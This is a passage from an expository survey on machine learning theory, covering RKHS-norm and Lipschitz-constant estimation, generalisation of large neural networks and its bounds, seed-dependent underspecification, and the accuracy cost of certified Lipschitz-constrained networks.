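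Both methods also estimate separate norms for small regions around the samples. The norm of a function on part of its domain is never larger than its norm on the whole, so the algorithm can take larger steps in regions where the function changes slowly. This helps when a function is steep only in unsafe regions, because the algorithm never needs a bound there. With local estimates, the assumption about the random functions has to hold in every region.

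### Extrapolating from finer grids

Another approach is to extrapolate from the lower bound on the norm of f. This bound, the norm of the interpolant, rises towards the norm of f as samples fill the domain. If we knew how fast the gap closes, we could work out the norm of f.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, prove such a rate for a family of kernels that includes exp(−|x − x′|). The gap ‖f‖² − ‖s‖² equals ‖f − s‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. If f is somewhat smoother than the space requires, this gap shrinks at least as fast as some power of the fill distance h. The method estimates this power, so the user doesn't have to know it.

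The first of their two algorithms samples f on a series of finer and finer grids, computes ‖s‖² for each, and fits the curve c − c′·h^b to the results. The curve equals c at h = 0, so the estimate of the norm is √c. The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It fits a power law to the size of the change from one interpolant to the next, then sums the remaining changes as a geometric series.

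They tested both on functions whose norms they could calculate exactly, using up to 513 points between −1 and 1. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) the results were:

| Function | True norm | First algorithm | Second algorithm (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1.52752 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 |
| x² | 1.59164 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 |
| e^(−x/2) | 1.73553 | 1.73555 | 1.73556 |
| (x² − 1)² | 1.27491 | 1.27491 | 1.27497 |
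| sin(2πx) | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| (x − 3)e^(x−1) − (x + 3)e^(−x−1) + 4 | 2.25659 | 2.25658 | 2.25777 |

For two smoother kernels, the estimates were within about 0.5% of the true norm wherever that norm was finite. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its estimate for the sine function is 0.00007 below the true norm. A small safety margin would cover a shortfall of that size, but the data cannot determine how large a margin is enough.

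The method can miss a feature that lies between grid points. For example, suppose the function is f(x) = x² plus a tent of height 0.1 that fits exactly between two neighbouring points of the finest grid. The tent changes none of the 513 records, so the first algorithm still returns 1.59172, but it raises the true norm to about 2.77. The smoothness assumption doesn't exclude this function, since the tent is no rougher than the absolute value of x in the first row. The method also needs grids fine enough to show the final rate of convergence. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are to some extent heuristic for finitely many samples. They compare this with the use of the normal distribution in statistics, where an exact theorem about infinite samples justifies an approximation for finite ones.

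They also tried the method on the controller of a simulated chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long, so engineers would like to replace it with a fast approximation. The reactor keeps its guarantees if the approximation stays within 0.0051 of the original everywhere. The first algorithm estimated the norm of the controller's map as 45.96. To check this value, they fitted an interpolant to 50 random states and found that its error stayed within the bound 45.96·P(x) at every point of a 100 by 100 grid.

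The check supports the error bound for this controller, but it is weaker evidence about the norm itself. The bound allows for the worst function of that norm, so a constant well below the true norm could have passed the same check.

The controller is also an unusually convenient unknown function because it is a computer program, so the team could evaluate it at any input, without noise and without risk. The method needs all three conditions, as well as a dense grid. The tests with two inputs used up to 81 points along each axis, which for ten inputs would mean about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ points. The method also does not cover the squared-exponential kernel, because nobody has yet proved the necessary kind of convergence rate for it.

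### Estimating the steepest slope

The simplest estimate of L is the steepest observed slope multiplied by a safety factor. The new assumption is that the function is nowhere steeper than this estimate. Fiedler and colleagues used a factor of 1.1 for LoSBO, which was reasonable because they knew the true function's values on a fine grid, but the same factor would be a guess with 20 scattered samples.

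A limit on how fast the slope changes makes the estimate rigorous. Suppose the samples lie on an interval at a spacing of Δ, with one at each end, and the second derivative of f is at most M in size. The slope between two neighbouring samples is the average of f′ over the gap between them, and f′ can differ from this average by at most MΔ/2 anywhere in the gap. Therefore

L ≤ steepest slope between neighbouring samples + MΔ/2.

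If the steepest slope is 3, the spacing is 0.1 and M = 20, then L is at most 4, which is 1 more than the steepest slope. Halving the spacing would halve that margin.

But data alone cannot bound M any more than they can bound L. We could estimate M from the data by assuming a limit on the third derivative, and so on, but some limit always has to come from outside the data. Assuming a value for M instead of L can still be worthwhile. If the samples are dense, a rough value of M is good enough because its effect shrinks with the spacing, whereas a rough value of L widens every error bound in proportion.

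Control engineers and specialists in global optimisation have proposed many estimators of L, and Fiedler and colleagues refer readers to Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) for an overview and for results on how many samples these estimators need. Any finite number of samples can suffice only under a restriction beyond a finite L, because a steep, narrow tent can fit between the sample points however many there are.

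### Knowledge from outside the data

Physical limits are the most reliable source of a bound. If a tank holds 10 kilograms of water and has a 2-kilowatt heater, the slope of temperature over time cannot exceed about 0.048 °C per second, whatever the control system does, because heating a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules. A Lipschitz constant also requires a limit on how fast the water can cool, which depends on the insulation, the room and whether anyone can pour in cold water. Physical arguments usually depend on assumptions like these, but an engineer can check them one by one.

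Sometimes the mechanism is known and only its parameters are uncertain. If a quantity decays as A·e^(−λt), with A at most 5 and λ at most 2, its slope never exceeds 5 × 2 = 10 in magnitude. This bound relies mostly on the decay formula, and if the engineer trusts that formula fully, fitting A and λ directly will give tighter bounds than the Lipschitz envelopes.

Known limits on a function's values and slope can sometimes supply a norm bound too. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on an interval, the squared norm is half the integral of f² + (f′)², plus half the sum of the squared values at the two ends. This formula reproduces the true norms in the table. If f stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope is at most 2, the squared norm is at most ½(1 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, so Γ = √3.5 ≈ 1.87 is a valid bound. However, there is little to gain from this bound, because every function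 that satisfies the two limits also satisfies it. Replacing the limits with Γ can therefore widen the range of possible values but not narrow it.

Smoother kernels require more. Fiedler and colleagues find no known formula for the RKHS norm that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. The formulas that apply to every kernel approach the norm from below when evaluated at finitely many points. Others express the norm through the function's frequencies. These explain why rapid oscillation increases the norm, but an engineer can't use them to determine how much the function describing a given machine oscillates.

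Stenger and colleagues suggest getting L from simulators and from sensitivity analysis, which studies how strongly a system's output reacts to each input. An engineer can run a simulator on a grid as fine as the computer allows, without wearing out or endangering the machine. This gives a Lipschitz constant for the simulator, but the machine's constant may be different even if their outputs agree closely. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(10,000x) to a function changes no output by more than 0.01, but the ripple's own slope reaches 100.

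If the machine stays within η of the simulator everywhere, the engineer can keep the simulator's constant and allow for η in the bounds, as with the Hénon function. But comparing the two at finitely many settings can't establish η, because their difference is itself an unknown function.

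## Do large neural networks get by without a restriction?

A large neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets to fit the data. Users rarely know a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound for the ground truth, and the hypothesis class can fit almost any set of outputs. Yet these networks often predict well on new data, and larger ones often predict better. This seems to refute the claim that learning needs a restriction.

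The accuracy of large neural networks refutes the idea that accurate learning needs a small hypothesis class. But people know about this accuracy because they measured it on held-out cases, and an experiment with random labels shows that the design of the networks alone could not have guaranteed it.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without regularisation, the general name for devices such as a penalty on large weights:

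| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

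All four networks classified every training image correctly when trained on the true labels. When trained on random labels, they classified almost as many training images correctly but only about 10% of the test images, which is no better than chance.

The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, it reached a test accuracy of 59.8% without regularisation, which is far above chance, and 77.8% with it. Regularisation does not reliably prevent memorisation, since a network with two kinds applied still fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

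Fitting arbitrary labels does not even take a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates:

1. Choose a direction in which the n inputs have n different positions, and number the inputs in that order.
2. Just before each position, place a hinge, a function that is zero up to that point and then rises in a straight line.
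3. Set the slope of the first hinge to give the right output at the first input. The second hinge is zero there, so its slope can correct the output at the second input without disturbing the first, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so this construction needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

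A small hypothesis class therefore can't explain the 86% accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could effectively represent only simple functions, they would have had high training error on the random labels.

The experiment also shows why the networks are no exception to the no-free-lunch theorems. With the same images and training procedure, the same network reached 86% accuracy for one ground truth and 10% for another. An accuracy guarantee made before seeing the labels and covering both ground truths could therefore be no higher than chance.

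### Where the accuracy comes from

When many functions fit the data, which one training tends to return is an implicit preference. This preference can arise in linear models without anyone intending it. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, each adjustment adds multiples of training inputs, and the method converges to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. With a kernel, the result is the minimum-norm interpolant s.

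Zhang and colleagues computed such an interpolant for the MNIST handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 1.2% of the test images. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different spaces, so comparing them is of little use, and choosing a good space mattered more than having a small norm.

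The randomness of the training method seems to matter less. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large networks on all the examples at every step instead of a random subset and got nearly the same accuracy. He also cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network happened to fit the training data, and found that these networks predicted about as well as conventionally trained ones. Wilson infers that among the weight settings that fit real data, those that also predict well take up a far larger volume than those that don't. Drawing weights at random is too slow for large networks, so the second experiment is much weaker evidence about a model with billions of weights.

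Test accuracy depends heavily on the architecture, the way the network combines its inputs. In the table, the Inception network and the three-layer fully connected network have similar numbers of weights, and both fitted all the training images without regularisation, but their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. The Inception network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it tends to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

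*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), by Goldblum and colleagues, argues for the remaining explanation, which is that real problems share a great deal of structure and neural networks are biased toward functions with that structure. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Most conceivable data have no short program, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in 1,000 bit sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Wolpert's theorem averages over all labellings, so almost all the labellings it covers are patternless ones that rarely occur in practice.

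These explanations are compatible, and the table supports combining them. Accuracy falls from 86% to 52% when the architecture is changed but the true labels are kept, and to 10% when the labels are changed but the architecture is kept. High accuracy therefore requires the network's preference to match the ground truth. Good evidence supports the empirical claim that real problems usually provide such a match, but nobody has turned it into a number like L or Γ that would bound the error at a given input.

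### Hard limits and soft preferences

Wilson argues that people should use a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple functions, instead of restricting the class. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of the input. If the data lie on a simple curve, the fit uses mainly the low powers, because they are penalized less. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still pass through every point by using the heavily penalized high powers.

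In another test, he fitted polynomials to between 10 and 100 points from three functions. At every sample size, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 predicted at least as well as both an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 and a quadratic. He also describes networks that are biased towards a symmetry but not restricted to it. They often matched networks with the symmetry built in when the data were exactly symmetric, and clearly beat them when the symmetry was only approximate.

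A soft preference can also explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well on average. We can picture the learned function as a smooth curve with a very narrow spike at each noisy sample. The spikes let the curve fit every sample, but they cover so few inputs that they barely change the average error. Wilson notes that Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting in linear regression, and that a Gaussian process reproduces it on CIFAR-10, so it isn't unique to neural networks.

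The overfitting is not always benign. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the randomised share grew. Even where the average error stays low, a function that spikes to fit noisy labels is wrong near every noisy sample.

Wilson calls hard restrictions "not only unnecessary" but "arguably undesirable". This is persuasive as advice about the hypothesis class, but it doesn't apply to pointwise guarantees, because a soft preference doesn't rule out any function. For example, choosing the minimum-norm interpolant is a soft preference, and bounding its error still requires assuming that the norm of the true function is at most some limit Γ.

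### Why the classical bounds fail

Most classical bounds on average error rely on uniform convergence. They limit the largest gap between observed and true error over every function in a set, so the limit holds for whichever function training picks. These include bounds based on the VC dimension and on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1. If a network can match them perfectly, the complexity is 1, its maximum, and the bound on the error is vacuous, meaning that it exceeds 100%.

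Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when the class includes only the functions that training actually returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, with examples that include linear classifiers and neural networks. In these examples, every function that gradient descent returns has a test error below some small ε, but uniform convergence over exactly these functions gives only a bound above 1 − ε.

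A toy learner shows how this can happen. Suppose that inputs come uniformly from a circle and the true label is always 0. The learner returns a function that is 1 at the points directly opposite its training inputs and 0 everywhere else. This function fits the training data, and its true error rate is zero because a new input almost never lands on one of those points. But for any sample of n inputs, training on the n opposite points would have produced a function that is wrong on the whole sample. That function also has a true error rate of zero, so the largest gap between sample error and true error over the learner's possible outputs is 100%, even though the gap for the function it actually returns is zero.

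Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result doesn't contradict the theorem that a learnable class must have uniform convergence. Learnability requires success under every distribution, while the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

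Other kinds of bound might do better, but they have limits too. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning method and every distribution. Jiang and colleagues had tested more than a dozen published bounds in 2020 and found no uniformly tight ones. Gastpar and colleagues prove that when a model has enough weights to fit anything, no bound computed from only the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight.

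The random-label experiment suggests why. When a network has fitted 50,000 random labels, the ground truth may also be random on all other images, in which case the network's true error is about 90%. Or the ground truth may be the function that the network computes, in which case the error is zero. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is too. A bound below 90% is false in the first case, and a bound of 90% or more is at least 90 points too high in the second. The full theorem needs a longer argument, because a bound may fail on rare training sets.

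Bounds that use knowledge of the learning algorithm face the same difficulty. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, no bound can be uniformly tight for it, so a bound that is tight on some tasks must be loose on others.

### A bound from the length of a description

Description-length bounds behave in this way. They are tight when the learned function has a short description and loose when it doesn't. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to every function that training might return, with no string forming the beginning of another. If the function h takes L(h) bits, its weight is P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). By a standard result, Kraft's inequality, these weights add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof, which Wilson gives in full, takes three steps:

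1. Consider one function h, fixed in advance, and n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).
2. Let δ be the total failure probability that the user accepts. Allow h the share δ·P(h), and choose t so that exp(−2nt²) equals this share.
3. The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for all the functions at once, including the one that training selects.

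Solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For example, suppose a model takes a million bits (125 kilobytes) to describe and is trained on ten million independent examples. With δ = 5%, the square root is √((693,147 + 3)/20,000,000) ≈ 0.186, so at 95% confidence the true error rate is at most about 19 percentage points above the training error. The correction for testing 1,000 models on the same cases works the same way, except that it divides the 5% equally among the models instead of giving a larger share to those with short descriptions.

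The proof assumes nothing about the ground truth and replaces a hard limit on the hypothesis class with a preference, expressed as the code. If the preference suits the task badly, the bound is loose but still holds. The bound doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems because nobody can guarantee beforehand that it will be small. A network that fits 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels has a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%, so it must take at least 117,000 bits to describe, except in the 5% of cases where the bound may fail.

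A function's code may be shorter in one programming language than in another. Wilson answers that a program for translating between two languages typically takes kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But it isn't negligible for CIFAR-10, where a 10-kilobyte translator adds 80,000 bits, enough on its own to make the square root 0.74 with 50,000 examples.

It is generally hard to describe a network briefly enough to get a useful bound. Storing the small Inception network's weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, which gives a bound on its error of over 1,900%. Bringing the square root down to 0.1 would require a description of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

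PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce the penalty by covering a collection of similar functions instead of one. The user specifies a probability distribution Q over functions and bounds the average error of a function drawn from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q replaces L(h) as the penalty. It measures how far Q departs from the original preference, P. Suppose a million weights could each take any of 1,024 neighbouring values without harming the predictions. The description can then leave out which of these values each weight has, which saves 10 bits per weight, or ten million bits in all.

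*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes the first non-vacuous bounds. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 for a small network with random weights on MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues later used compression to obtain one for ImageNet. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues showed that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

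The 2025 paper raises the objection that such bounds usually cover a compressed version of the network, not necessarily the original. Wilson replies that the compressed version often predicts nearly as well as the original. That is a good reason to use the compressed version, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the original.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. This loss can be arbitrarily large, so the basic formula doesn't apply. Researchers bound the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum.

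Lotfi and colleagues used a method called SubLoRA to build the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025). SubLoRA lets training change the weights in only a few directions, so the change takes few bits to describe (*Bound to Disagree*, 2026). These bounds limit the expected loss on a whole document, with documents as the independent examples. A second paper by Lotfi and colleagues that year instead bounded the expected loss on each token given the text before it. This increases the number of examples from the number of documents to the number of tokens, but it requires a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data because tokens within a document depend on each other.

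Finzi and colleagues also bound the loss per token, for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. In the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use in *Requential Coding*, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C.

Here C is essentially the description length times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. V is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The ratio of 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as in GPT-2, give these values:

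| Bits per weight | C | Bound on the gap, in units of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.109 | 13.5 + 1.05·Σ |
| 4 | 0.139 | 2.03 + 0.37·Σ |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.64 + 0.19·Σ |

At 32 bits per weight, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing. Finzi and colleagues reached about 4 bits by rounding the weights. Qiu and colleagues reached nearly 1 bit by describing the training process instead of the weights. In their method, a student model proposes random training texts drawn from its own predictions, and a teacher model, trained on real text, determines which proposal the student learns from. The code records only these choices. Anyone with the code and the same random-number generator can repeat the student's training and recover its weights exactly. When the teacher's predictions are close to the student's, each choice takes few bits to record, however many weights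 the student has.

At this ratio, the bounds tighten as the models grow, because they need fewer bits per weight. The bounds also beat an idealised 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the description grew faster than the training loss fell. The guarantee covers the student's smoothed predictions, not those of the teacher or of a model trained in the usual way.

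The choice of preference matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt, the text that instructs a model, instead of the model's error. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to describe if all prompts are equally likely beforehand. With 100 examples, the basic formula then gives a gap of 1.05, which is vacuous. If a language model's preference for natural text reduced the description to 3 bits per token, the gap would be 0.47.

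### Equal scores, different functions

All these bounds limit the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data. Like held-out tests, they don't rule out a model that fails on every input of a rare kind, and they don't cover inputs from a different source.

Many functions can share the same low average, and training may return any of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out cases. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, which is 0.3 per day both for β = 1.3 and D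 = 1 and for β = 0.4 and D = 10. The first pair leads to a peak at which about 3% of the population is infected, and the second to a peak of about 40%.

To look for the same problem in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The team also trained 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, starting from a version already trained on another large image collection. This table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

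| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of ResNet-50 varied 24 times as much across copies on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's accuracy on standard images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the standard images on average, so at least one of them was wrong on each of those images. They disagreed on 51% of images showing objects in unusual settings.

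The problem persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of recordings six times, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, it differed by up to 8.57 points. The version that scored best on the original collection scored worst on Common Voice. Three versions of a larger model differed by 0.06 points on the original collection and 2.66 points on Common Voice. Adapting the smaller model to 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

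Evidence from language models is mixed on whether size helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smaller ones did not, and agreement was less reliable on rare tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of small language models, with up to 410 million weights, and found some runs that behaved quite differently from the rest.

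*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that overall scores can hide differences in which cases models get right. Two models that are each right on 60% of cases may both be right on only 20%.

Even if networks trained from different random seeds agreed, their predictions could still be wrong, because the networks share their data, architecture and training method and so can make the same mistake.

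## What does it cost to build a Lipschitz bound into a neural network?

An error bound for a trained network can use two Lipschitz constants, one for the ground truth and one for the network, L̂. Engineers can control only L̂, which is often very large in ordinary networks. A large L̂ allows adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for anyone to notice but enough to make the network assign them to a different class. A small L̂ limits how much such changes can affect the network's output, but achieving it usually lowers accuracy and takes extra computation, and it may require a larger network.

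### Multiplying the layers

A simple network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on each coordinate. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 4, together they stretch distances by at most 12, so the product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on L̂.

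The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network has ten layers of norm 2, where the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers cancels out, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 1,024. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

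Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how far misalignment between layers can lower a network's Lipschitz constant below the product of the layers' constants. If each layer stretches one direction far more than the others, and these directions are random, each activation between two layers lowers the network's constant by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activations between them, so the product would be about 97 times too large. The gap is smaller for real layers, because they stretch several directions strongly.

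L̂ is hard to calculate exactly because it is the steepest slope across all the regions on which a ReLU network is linear, and the number of regions can be enormous. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A grid search is good enough for networks with up to about five inputs.

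*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that guaranteeing an estimate of L̂ within any fixed factor is also NP-hard in the worst case for three-layer networks. Such an estimate would have to be zero exactly when L̂ is zero. Applying a ReLU to the output of a two-layer network without bias vectors gives a three-layer network whose output at zero is zero. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero exactly when the original network's output is never positive, and deciding whether that holds is already NP-hard.

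Practical estimators therefore compute only an upper bound, but one smaller than the product. According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), most use the fact that a ReLU's output rises with its input, expressed as a matrix condition that an optimisation program can handle. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 10.3 for a network with 97.8% accuracy on the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, its method reduced the bound from 35.45 to 13.58. For the standard image network ResNet18 on ImageNet, the bounds still ranged from about 52,500 to 196,000, and one of the methods compared could not handle the network.

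### Holding every layer to 1

Engineers can avoid the estimation problem by designing every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 too. The simplest way is to divide each W by its spectral norm. This preserves length in the direction W stretches most, but it can shrink vectors in other directions. If every layer halves a given direction, ten layers shrink it by a factor of 1,024, and the network nearly loses the information it carried. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

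*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to keep W orthogonal during training. Adding a penalty to the training loss pushes W towards an orthogonal matrix but doesn't guarantee that it becomes one. Another option is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, this exponential is a rotation. W then stays orthogonal throughout training, but evaluating the formula adds computation to every step.

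A third approach is to start from an orthogonal W and multiply it by a small rotation at each step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found that small steps allow an approximation to the matrix exponential that takes little compute, with one correction per pass through the data to remove accumulated error. On ImageNet, their network with one billion weights takes 8.9 minutes per pass on a machine with eight H100 processors. BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) takes 10.5 minutes with only 86 million weights.

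These methods do not cover the standard attention layers in language models. Such a layer multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on those inputs, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

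### From a lead to a radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the Euclidean norm, and the top score leads the second by m. The certificate takes three steps to derive:

1. Changing the input by a distance r changes the list of scores by a vector e of length at most r.
2. For another class to catch up, its score must rise relative to the leader's by at least m.
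3. The shortest change that achieves this lowers the leader by m/2 and raises the other class by m/2. Its length is √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2.

So no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can alter the predicted class. If the Lipschitz constant is L̂ instead of 1, this radius is m/(L̂√2). Computing the radius takes only one run of the network, because m comes from the scores.

A large lead guarantees robustness over a large distance only if the Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An unconstrained ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a lead of only about 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

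The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that always answers "dog", for example, is perfectly stable. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog with a large lead, it will make the same mistake on every image within the radius.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. This is an average over images like those in the test, and it assumes that each image's true class stays the same within the radius.

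Even the guarantee of stability can fail in software, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The usual way to compute a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L̂ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one widely used certifier. In a demonstration, the certifier certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

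### Accuracy at stated radii

The usual tests scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measure a change by its Euclidean length over all the values. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each. Hu and colleagues give these results for CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered test images:

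| Network | Extra computer-generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

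Unconstrained residual networks typically reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best Lipschitz network comes within a few percentage points of that on clean images, but it uses far more weights, and its answers are certified correct for little more than half of the test images at the largest perturbation radius.

The gap is much wider on ImageNet. The last row shows the mean for the unconstrained ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds:

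| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million weights, with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% at 36/255 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| ResNet-50, unconstrained | 75.9% | not reported |

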